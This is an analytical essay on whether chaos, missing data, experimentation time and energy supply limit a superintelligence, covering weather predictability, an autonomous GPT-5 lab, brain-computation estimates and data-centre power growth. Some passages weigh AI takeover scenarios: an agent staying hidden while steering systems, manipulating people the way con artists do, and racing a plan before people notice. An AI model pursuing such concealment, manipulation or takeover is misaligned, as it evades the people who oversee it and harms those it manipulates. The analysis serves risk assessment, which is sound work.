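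Newer estimates are somewhat longer than two weeks. Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics now reach about ten days. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing the starting errors to a tenth would extend this to about 15 days, which implies that errors double roughly every day and a half. Falko Judt and Tobias Selz compared nearly identical simulations of the atmosphere and found that the differences stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher put the limit for ensemble forecasts, which average out random errors, at about 23 days.

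Vonich and Hakim claim a much longer limit. They ran GraphCast and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They calculated how to change the starting values to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted values reduced the error of the ten-day forecast by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 longer runs, the correlation between the forecast and actual pressure patterns stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. Some skill remained until day 33.

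Vonich and Hakim found their starting values by using the weather they were trying to predict, so their result does not show that anyone can forecast the weather a month ahead. They leave open whether a forecaster could find such values in time. Some of their adjustments to the starting values also seem to correct for flaws in GraphCast. When they gave the same starting values to another network, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%.

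GraphCast may also be too stable to measure the limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI weather models all struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, which Lorenz's argument depends on. The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used has grid cells about 110 kilometres wide, far too coarse to represent individual storms, and they apply their result only to large-scale weather. A model in which small errors grow too slowly will make the weather look more predictable than it is, so an estimate of two to three weeks still seems reasonable.

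Beyond the limit, forecasters can still predict averages. They know roughly how many wet days to expect in Paris next spring, but not which days will be wet. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They warn that in more complicated systems the statistics themselves can change unpredictably.

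### Acting without a long forecast

Heninger concludes that nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently in a system they cannot predict. But he also describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at ramps that score points and return it to them, so the ball spends little time among the disks. Critics reply that he has shown a limit on predicting pinball, not on playing it, because a player can avoid the chaotic part of the table.

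Players can also correct the ball's path as they go. Suppose a machine bounces the ball back and forth between two disks, measuring its path and nudging it after each bounce. If the measurement and the nudge are together off by 0.2 millimetres, the ball reaches the next disk about a millimetre off, and the machine corrects it again. Because the machine has to predict only one bounce at a time, the error never builds up, and it could continue for a thousand bounces with equipment far less precise than an atom's width.

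A third option is to change the system. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays upright without any sensor or computer if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. Similarly, a town that can't forecast floods a month ahead can build its houses on higher ground.

Critics also object that Heninger's argument would rule out things people have already done in the same chaotic world, such as flying to the Moon and surviving winters in Antarctica. A superintelligence could do little better than people only if people had already found most of what is predictable or controllable, and chaos theory doesn't show that they have.

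Feedback works only if the agent can observe the system and act on it before the error grows too large, so the time between corrections must be shorter than the prediction time in the formula. The agent also needs enough force to change the system's course. In theory, a tiny push could redirect a hurricane weeks later, but choosing the right push requires a forecast that far ahead. An agent that waits until it can forecast the storm's path needs a much larger push. Other people may also intervene and undo the agent's work. If the agent loses contact with the system, or can't intervene often because it has to stay hidden, the errors grow again.

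The same applies to controlling people. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, and so make precise, long-term manipulation harder. But con artists succeed without predicting every reply, because they adjust to what the victim says. Chaos would therefore protect someone better from a single message meant to take effect months later than from a conversation.

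### Facts that nobody has measured

Even a computer that solved Schrödinger's equation exactly could not determine the exact band gap of a block of silicon without more information about the block. Crystalline silicon has a band gap of about 1.1 electronvolts at room temperature, while the disordered form used in some thin solar panels has a band gap of about 1.7. The band gap also depends on impurities, temperature and pressure. The computer could calculate the band gap for any combination of these, but someone would have to examine the block to find out which combination it has.

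Another example is an AI that must guess an employee's password on the first try from only a week of their chats. There are 36^10, or about 3.7 × 10^15, passwords made of ten lower-case letters and digits. If the employee picked one at random, the chats contain no information about it, and a superintelligence has the same one chance in 3.7 × 10^15 as anyone else.

Most people don't choose passwords at random, so the AI could improve its guesses by favouring common passwords and words in the employee's language. Further reasoning soon stops helping, though. If the password is the name of the employee's first cat, which a stranger named twenty years ago, the AI can guess a popular cat name but can't tell from the chats whether it is right.

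Simulating the employee's brain would not supply the missing data, because the AI doesn't know what to simulate. In a very crude model, the brain has 100 billion neurons, each either on or off. Even if the AI already knew the state of 99% of them, describing the remaining billion would take a billion bits. A week of chats totalling 100,000 words contains about 5 million bits of text, so an enormous number of different brains would be consistent with the same chats.

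Unlike the error in a chaotic system, missing data can often be collected. The AI could ask the cat's name, and the physicist could measure the silicon. A coin toss looks random to a spectator, but a robot with a high-speed camera may be able to predict it from the coin's motion. But collecting data requires acting in the world, and sometimes the data don't exist until someone does an experiment. For example, an AI that has read every paper about a drug can't look up a side effect nobody has tested for.

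### Technology without trial and error

Some people who worry about AI imagine a superintelligence that takes over by designing a decisive new technology through calculation and making it work almost immediately. Sceptics reply that such a plan has many parts, each relying on approximate predictions about things nobody has built. If five stages each have a 90% chance of working the first time, the whole plan has a 59% chance. At 50% each, it has a 3% chance. A second, independent attempt at each stage would raise these figures to 95% and 24%, which shows how valuable testing is. But tests take time and give other people more chances to notice the plan.

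The blogger Nikita Sokolsky made a historical version of this argument in 2022, in *Contra EY*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Even the fast engineering projects he cites built on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built a new fighter aircraft in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna took 45 days to get from the coronavirus's genetic sequence to a first batch of vaccine. LEDs took at least 30 years to get from early experiments to commercial lighting, and the first mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after researchers first made synthetic mRNA. Sokolsky expects an AI to need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers and suppliers.

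He also argues that greater intelligence may not speed up research in proportion. He cites economists who found that keeping chips improving at the same rate took 18 times as much research effort as it did in 1971. On manufacturing delays, he quotes a commenter who says that a complex chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to make from raw materials, even when the machines already exist.

His readers raised several objections:

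- The historical delays include years when few people were working on the problem, or when engineers were waiting for better materials.
- An AI would start with today's physics and the results of every published experiment, which earlier inventors did not have.
- It could find approximations that people have missed, as AlphaFold did for the shapes of proteins.
- It could choose designs that are easy to predict, even if they need more parts.

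The last objection is the strongest, because a designer needs only one design that works. Designers can also allow for errors. If the strength of a part varies by 5% in ways that are hard to calculate, the designer can make it 10% stronger than necessary. This helps when the designer knows how large the errors are, but not when the failure is one nobody has thought of, such as two parts sticking together. Finding such failures is one of the main purposes of a prototype.

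Sokolsky's 30 years is not a good estimate either, because it counts the years a technology took instead of the experiments it needed. One commenter agreed with him that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but doubted that it would be as slow as people, especially if people cooperated. That depends on two numbers:

time ≥ rounds of experiments that must come one after another × time per round

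A reasoner that learns more from each experiment can reduce the first number, and robots can reduce the second.

### What an automated laboratory needed

An automated laboratory in Boston provides recent figures for both. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, to robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the recipes, the robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch.

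The laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in six rounds over six months, and other tests brought the project's totals to over 36,000 recipes and 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the published record of $698, and produced 27% more of it per litre.

Reasoning replaced many experiments here. Twenty ingredients at only five concentrations would give about 10^14 possible recipes, and the laboratory needed to test only a tiny fraction of them. GPT-5 also suggested several useful ingredients before the researchers showed it the record-holding paper, which used some of the same ones. But it still needed experimental results to find the best recipe. It designed the first 7,502 recipes without any results, and costs continued to fall as it received more data.

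The researchers also contributed to the improvement. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper reporting the record result, and they improved the DNA and the cell extract. Performance then jumped, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. The researchers compared the result with a published recipe rather than a conventional search program, so it's unclear how well such a program would have done with the same number of plates.

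People still had to prepare and load the chemicals, buy new ingredients and write the robots' instructions. In the first round, supposedly identical samples often differed by more than 40%, and staff had to adjust the chemicals by hand before the robots could measure them out reliably. GPT-5 made serious design errors on only two of the 480 plates. On one of them, a unit conversion error left nothing but two kinds of sugar in every sample.

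Most samples took 20 hours to react. If all the plates in a round had run at once, six rounds would have taken five days of reaction time, less than 3% of the six months. The rest went on preparing, running and improving the experiments. The pace increased, and the last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. At that pace, a project that needed 100 rounds would take five and a half years, compared with 12 weeks if the reactions were the only delay.

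OpenAI describes repeated experimentation as the bottleneck in much of life science and says autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. This project reduced the bottleneck for one well-understood process. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant and says that biologists, unlike mathematicians, cannot check their ideas by computation alone. The new recipes also did not work for every protein. When the researchers tried one recipe on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine.

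A newer model might need fewer rounds, and a larger laboratory could run more plates at once, but each reaction would still take 20 hours. Many experiments take far longer. Testing whether a new material survives ten years outdoors takes ten years unless engineers can speed up the ageing, for example with heat. They then need evidence from other experiments that the heated material fails in the same way as material left outside.

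## How much power a superhuman intelligence would need

In a 2023 paper, Stiefel and Coggan argue that energy rules out a superintelligence built from present-day chips. They estimate how much power it would need by starting from the human brain. They don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and suggest that machines made of large organic molecules might one day compute as efficiently as brains.

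### The equation

Stiefel and Coggan multiply four numbers:

power = brain power × f × G × s

- Brain power is 12 watts.
- f is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain to do the same computation. They put it at 2.7 × 10^13.
- G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, which they take to be all 8 billion.
- s is how far the machine has to surpass them. They use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one.

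The product is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. If the machine has to surpass only one person, G is 1 and the product falls to 9.7 × 10^14 watts. The United States had 1.2 × 10^12 watts of generating capacity in 2022, so even this smaller machine would need about 800 times as much.

The values for G and s are rough guesses. Stiefel and Coggan include all of humanity because people achieve far more in groups than alone, but they also say that ten people don't achieve ten times as much as one. Most of the 8 billion are also not working on the same problem. A machine that replaced a research organisation of 10,000 people would have a G of 10,000. The value of s is based on brain size, which is a poor measure of intelligence. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* gives elephants about 250 billion neurons and humans about 80 billion, so by the chimpanzee rule, elephants should be as far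 above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees.

Even with G and s both set to 1, however, the equation gives 3.2 × 10^14 watts. Almost all of that comes from f.

### Where f comes from

Brain power multiplied by f is just the power of a computer that does one brain's work. The 12 watts therefore cancels out, and it makes no difference that many other estimates put the brain at 20 watts. Stiefel and Coggan take the computer's power from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail:

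1. Blue Brain's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so the same simulation of a human brain would draw 2.7 gigawatts.
3. The supercomputer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second, which is about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Keeping up would take 30,000 times the power, or about 8 × 10^13 watts.

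The paper contains an arithmetic error between the second and third steps. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million, but the paper gives 900 million and multiplies it by 30,000 to get f. The correct product is about 7 × 10^12, a quarter of the published value. This lowers the one-person estimate to 2.4 × 10^14 watts, which is still 200 times American generating capacity, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

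Detailed brain simulations have become much faster since then. In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections. According to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the simulation represents each neuron as a tree of interacting compartments and takes about 32 seconds to simulate one second. Fugaku draws roughly 30 megawatts at full load. If the simulation used the whole machine, each simulated second took about 10^9 joules, an eighth of Blue Brain's figure. The comparison is approximate because the two models differ in detail. Scaled up to a human brain and run in real time, the Fugaku simulation would draw about 10 terawatts, half the power humanity uses.

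### Whether thinking requires a simulated brain

These figures are relevant to AI only if an intelligent machine has to do as much computation as a detailed brain simulation. Stiefel and Coggan say that it does, even though it need not copy the brain's structure, and they refuse to count "shortcuts" through clever programming. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it.

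The comparison fails because the cart's weight and the road's friction determine the work needed, but a mental task doesn't determine the amount of computation in the same way. Suppose a person takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper. Simulating that person's brain for those five minutes at Blue Brain's level of detail would take about 2 × 10^16 joules, more than all American power stations together would produce in five hours at full capacity. A pocket calculator gets the same answer using less than a joule.

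Stiefel and Coggan would reply that multiplication is a limited domain, unlike general intelligence. They say the same about chess and writing text. Success at one task doesn't prove that a machine could do everything a person can, but they offer no evidence that the shortcuts stop working when tasks become more general. They also describe their value for f as a lower bound, because the simulation leaves out gene activity, learning and many other processes in cells. Treating it as a lower bound makes sense only if a machine needs those processes to think.

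People build detailed brain simulations for other reasons. The Fugaku researchers want to study how damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spreads through the cortex, which requires biological detail that a theorem-proving machine wouldn't need.

Stiefel and Coggan also consider a machine that performs the brain's functions without its biological detail, and suppose that this might improve efficiency by a factor of 1,000. They say this would reduce the energy problem without solving it. But for the one-person case, it would lower even their uncorrected figure to 970 gigawatts, which is below American generating capacity, and the corrected figure to 240 gigawatts.

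### Estimates of the brain's computation

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task as well as a brain. He researched this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts.

His main method counts the signals between neurons. A process inside a cell can affect what a person thinks or does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest. The calculation goes as follows:

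1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other.
2. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. One FLOP per signal is enough for a simple model of its effect on the next neuron. Allowing up to 100 FLOP for possible complications gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Working out whether each of the 10^11 neurons fires takes a similar amount of computation, at 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits in the same range. Some of the slower chemical processes that Stiefel and Coggan emphasise may also be important, but a process that takes minutes needs far fewer updates than one that takes milliseconds, so including it may add little computation.

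A second method scales up from a task that computers can already do. An image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. He calls these guesses "very made-up". They imply 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Estimates based on networks that imitate the retina are higher, from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, but he gives them less weight.

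He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses a higher figure of 10^16, and *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) calculates 6 × 10^18. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 from a 2008 study. The high figures in that range are for copying a brain in fine physical detail, which may not be necessary for matching its abilities.

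Blue Brain's simulation is near the middle of that range. At the full rate Stiefel and Coggan give for it, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. The Landauer limit would hold an ordinary computer running on the brain's 20 watts to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, even if each FLOP erased only one bit. The brain's operations may not resemble FLOPs, so this doesn't prove that the simulation does unnecessary work. But it would be surprising if the brain's thinking depended on about 60 times as much arithmetic as a perfect conventional computer could do with the same power.

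### The equation with different inputs

Sharma says that Nvidia's B200, a 2024 AI chip, uses about one kilowatt, and estimates that current AI hardware sustains 10^12 FLOP per joule in real use. At that efficiency, one kilowatt provides 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. Dividing 1,000 watts by 12 gives an f of 83, or about 100.

The difference from Stiefel and Coggan's corrected f is a factor of almost 80 billion. More efficient hardware accounts for a factor of about 185, because Blue Brain's computer performed only 5.4 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. The remaining factor of about 420 million comes from doing less computation.

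With an f of 100 and the other inputs unchanged, the results are:

one superhuman mind = 12 × 100 × 1 × 3 = 3,600 watts

three times all of humanity = 12 × 100 × 8 billion × 3 = 29 terawatts

The first is the average power use of three American households. The second is more than the 20 terawatts that humanity currently gets from all sources. Energy therefore limits how many such minds can run at once and how fast they think, but it doesn't prevent one from existing. A mind that ran a thousand times faster would draw 3.6 megawatts.

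The estimate of the brain's computation matters a great deal. The table keeps s at 3 and scales the power in proportion.

| FLOP/s per brain | Source of the estimate | Power for one superhuman mind | Minds that US capacity could run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low | 36 watts | 33 billion |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, central | 3.6 kilowatts | 330 million |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high | 360 kilowatts | 3.3 million |
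| 6 × 10^18 | Ma and Guo | 22 megawatts | 53,000 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 3.6 gigawatts | 330 |
| 4 × 10^23 | Blue Brain's level of detail | 1.5 terawatts | fewer than one |

Only the last row rules out even a single mind, and it does so narrowly. In the row above it, one mind would need about half the output of the largest American power plant, which would be extremely expensive, but a government could probably manage it. An error of a factor of 100 in Carlsmith's central estimate would greatly change how many AI workers the economy could support, but would barely affect whether a superintelligence could be built.

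These numbers cover only hardware, but a machine also needs the right software. Sharma estimates that the world's data centres provided between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s for AI in 2024. At Carlsmith's central estimate, that is enough to match 2 to 11 million human brains, yet nobody had built a superintelligence. Carlsmith warns that creating the software could be extremely difficult even with enough computing power to run it.

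### Memory and shared chips

The figure of 3.6 kilowatts also holds only if the chips have enough memory and can access it quickly. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest of the 170 AI chips and systems he compares has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing that much information would take about 200 to 2,000 of them. At one kilowatt each, they would draw between 200 kilowatts and 2 megawatts. Memory has limited brain simulations before. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

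AI companies get round part of this problem with batching, which means answering many requests at once with the same copy of the model. The chips fetch each parameter from memory once and use it for every request in the batch. Cannell estimates that fetching all the connection strengths of a brain-sized network takes about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. If the arithmetic takes one kilowatt per mind, the total for each is:

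power per mind = 1 kilowatt + 300 kilowatts ÷ number of minds in the batch

One mind running alone would draw 301 kilowatts, but a thousand running together would draw 1.3 kilowatts each. They would have to be copies of the same mind working on different things, as when a chatbot serves many users at once. The first superhuman mind might therefore need a small data centre, but each further copy would add only about one kilowatt. Brains don't need to be run together in batches like this because they store information where they use it.

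### Energy per word and per task

AI systems now do some of the same work as people, so we can compare their energy use directly instead of relying on estimates of FLOP/s. Olin-Ammentorp does this for language. People speak about 200 words per minute, and the brain uses 20 watts, so it uses about 6 joules per word. He compared this figure with published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia's AI chips, including the H100, counting two tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per word. The models used less energy per word than the brain.

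This comparison favors the models because they were running in large batches and the figures leave out training. It also counts the brain's full 20 watts, some of which goes to seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive while a person talks, but a person can't switch those functions off to save energy.

Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's reply uses 2,160 joules, enough to run a human brain for 108 seconds. Simulating those 108 seconds at Blue Brain's level of detail would take about 8 × 10^15 joules, nearly four trillion times as much. Language models don't need that much computation to hold a conversation or write a program, whatever else they may lack.

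Training adds a large one-time use of energy. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years, which is 22 megawatt-hours at 100 watts. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use at least 20,000 megawatt-hours on H100 chips, about 900 times as much. People therefore learn with much less energy than current AI, although a trained model can be copied, while each person has to learn separately. The same 20,000 megawatt-hours would simulate less than one second of a human brain at Blue Brain's level of detail.

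Longer tasks take more energy because the model writes more. At 6 joules per word, an AI agent that writes a million words of reasoning and code to complete a programming project would use 1.7 kilowatt-hours, as much energy as a programmer's brain uses in three and a half days. Real agents may use considerably more, since they reread long documents and abandon failed attempts.

Stiefel and Coggan wrote in 2023 that even building a footpath took more computation than any AI could manage. In their view, true intelligence must include agency and the ability to adapt. Since then, GPT-5 has planned successive rounds of experiments for the robots at Ginkgo Bioworks. This work required some planning and adaptation, and GPT-5 did it on ordinary data-centre chips, though it isn't superintelligent and the task didn't involve construction work.

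### Watts per intelligence

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a general measure to replace case-by-case comparisons like these. It divides a system's power by its score on a set of tasks, each weighted by difficulty. If a 1,000-watt system scores 0.8 and a 100-watt system scores 0.5, they use 1,250 and 200 watts per unit of intelligence. The 100-watt system is more efficient, but it may be unable to do the hardest tasks no matter how many copies run.

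Perrier also derives a minimum for this ratio:

watts per unit of intelligence ≥ F × k T ln 2 ÷ (α × time)

F is how many times more energy the hardware uses than the Landauer limit requires, and α is the most intelligence a system can get from each irreversible bit operation. Engineers can therefore save energy with better hardware or better algorithms. Stiefel and Coggan's f combines the effects of hardware and algorithms, which is why they treat a wasteful simulation as evidence about the limits of chips.

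We can't yet use the formula to calculate how much power a superintelligence needs, because nobody knows α. The formula also assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations. Perrier argues that planning requires a system to merge or overwrite memories, but acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the approach applies. A reversible computer could reach the same plan with far fewer erasures, and would then have a much higher α. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a more modest measure, in bits per joule, and explicitly presents it as an efficiency report rather than a universal intelligence score. A comparison between two systems is valid only if it includes the same energy uses for both over the same period.

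### Whether the brain is close to the physical limit

If brains are already about as efficient as physics allows, better hardware can bring the 3.6 kilowatts down to tens of watts but not much further. If they are far from the limit, a data centre might eventually run millions of times more minds than it could at the brain's efficiency. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limit. Cannell puts it within about one, given the brain's size, for three reasons:

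- A switch that uses only about the Landauer limit to store a bit gets it wrong almost half the time. Reliable switching takes about 50 times as much energy.
- A synapse does something like a multiplication with continuous quantities. At 8-bit precision, this takes about 100,000 charged particles, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain.
- Sending signals along the brain's wiring takes roughly another watt.

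Together these come to at most a few watts, and Cannell puts the brain's actual use at about 10.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. A computer can recover most of the energy it uses to store a bit reliably, so it only has to release the Landauer limit as heat. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's estimate of about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

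Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which can't recover this energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. That settles most of the disagreement about physics. The critics are right about the thermodynamic limit, and Cannell may be right about machines that engineers can build in the near future. His view also fits the estimate by Ho and colleagues that conventional chips can become about 200 times more efficient. If f is 100, this would make chips about twice as efficient as brains.

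Neither side's position supports Stiefel and Coggan. If Cannell is right that machines can never be more efficient than the brain, f stops at 1, and matching all of humanity three times over would take 290 gigawatts, about a quarter of American generating capacity. If machines could become a million times more efficient than brains, as Yudkowsky's figure would allow, the same task would take 290 kilowatts, the average consumption of about 240 American households.

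## Electricity and chips as limits on AI growth

On most estimates, a company could get enough electricity to run one superhuman mind, but limited electricity could still slow AI progress. Companies have improved their models largely by using more computation each year, which takes more chips, power and money. The practical version of the energy argument is that one of these three will run short.

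### The energy of one large training run

The largest training run of known size produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the data centre got 4 × 10^11 useful FLOP from each joule, then:

energy = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 1.25 × 10^15 joules, or about 350 gigawatt-hours

That efficiency is well below the 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule that an H100 chip can reach at best. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a forecast from August 2024, explains part of the gap. The chip itself draws 700 watts, but its share of the networking, cooling and other equipment brings the total to 1,700. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assume that training runs achieve 40% of the hardware's full rate. The H100's effective efficiency is then:

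1.4 × 10^12 × (700 ÷ 1,700) × 0.4 = 2.3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule

The estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 is almost the same. Its training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts for 72 days, or 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. This is only a partial check, because the 27-megawatt figure is also based on an assumed 1,700 watts per chip. Pilz and colleagues found that AI supercomputers become 1.34 times as efficient each year, so 4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule is about right for hardware two years newer than Llama's. At Llama's efficiency, Grok 4 would have taken about 580 gigawatt-hours.

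Ostrovsky writes that training Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The comparison makes sense if it counts all energy, including fuel for cars, heating and factories. Americans each use roughly 80 megawatt-hours a year by that measure, or 320 gigawatt-hours for the town. Household electricity for the town is only about 17 gigawatt-hours a year, and training Grok 4 with that much energy would require chips six times as efficient as an H100 at its best.

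In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing hardware. At that power, a training run that uses 350 gigawatt-hours takes about 15 days. Companies usually spread training over months, and over 100 days the same run needs only 145 megawatts. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres typically pay, electricity for the run costs $30 million. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of the first Colossus, where xAI trained Grok 4, cost $7 billion.

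Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development. If energy use is split in the same proportion, developing a model of this size takes more than 1,400 gigawatt-hours.

### How fast demand is growing

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and measured the trend among those that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened.

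| Quantity | Yearly growth |
| --- | --- |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times |
| FLOP/s of the leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times |
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.6 times |
| Power | 2.0 times |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times |
| FLOP/s per watt | 1.34 times |

Training compute has grown faster than the machines' performance partly because training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year. This can't continue for much longer. At that rate, a 100-day run would grow to a year in less than four years, and Epoch AI's 2024 forecast described longer runs as unlikely because better chips and methods would make them obsolete before they finished. Companies' own machines have also improved faster than the average in the table, by about 3 times a year counting the switch to lower-precision arithmetic. Combined with the longer runs, that gives growth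 of about 4.2 times a year, close to the observed growth in training compute.

The power trend has to slow as well. If a 946-megawatt site doubled its power every year, it would need 484 gigawatts after nine years, more than the 477 gigawatts that all American power stations generated on average in 2023. Computing power could then keep growing 2.5-fold a year only if efficiency rose much faster. If a company could add just 20% more power each year, its hardware would have to become 2.1 times as efficient annually. After about seven years at that rate, conventional chips would have used up the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues think is possible.

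So far the trend has not slowed. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, above Colossus 2 by November, with about 1,037 megawatts. The ranking is uncertain because one in five estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is only a little more than double New Carlisle's capacity, a year and a half later, so growth will slow unless someone starts a bigger project soon.

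Total electricity use by data centres is growing more slowly. The IEA estimates it at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, and projects about 945 in 2030, or 14% growth a year from 2025. Most data centres still do work other than AI, such as hosting websites. Under this projection, data centres would use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, according to Our World in Data, and AI centres would account for about half of that, an average of 54 gigawatts.

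The IEA's scenario therefore assumes that the AI boom will slow sharply. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, and five more doublings would bring that to 960 gigawatts. Ostrovsky's extension of the trend reaches 100 gigawatts in 2030 for the United States alone. The starting figure depends on what is counted. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives just over 10 gigawatts for the same period, which is about what 15 million H100s draw without the equipment around them.

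### Connecting to the grid

A data centre can be built much faster than the power lines that supply it. Before connecting a large new user or power station, the grid operator must study how the connection would change the flow of electricity and what needs upgrading. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and now waits 55 months. It argues that the country has a shortage of connections rather than energy.

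Electrical equipment is also scarce. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* says that transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, used to arrive within 24 to 30 months and now take four or five years. Nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. The utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centres, and Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026.

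Some regions may also have too few power stations. In 2025, PJM, the largest American grid operator, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* concludes that nobody can build power infrastructure fast enough for AI, because a data centre takes a year to build and new energy infrastructure can take a decade.

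That conclusion assumes that every data centre needs full power at every moment. Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks, usually during heat waves or cold spells, and much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% at those peaks, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Duke University report estimates that roughly 100 gigawatts are available without new power stations or lines.

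The lost computing would cost little. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, so if its hardware lasts five years, 22 idle hours a year would waste about $18 million. Waiting a year for a connection would waste $7 billion if the chips were already there. But a training run needs steady power, the grid operator has to be certain that the data centre will switch off when asked, and a national total doesn't show whether a local line has room. Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be switching off on request if it were easy.

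Data centres can also cause problems by disconnecting suddenly. 404 Media reports that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when a data centre dropped off PJM's grid. A site that cuts its demand to help the grid has to do so gradually and on request.

### Generating power on site

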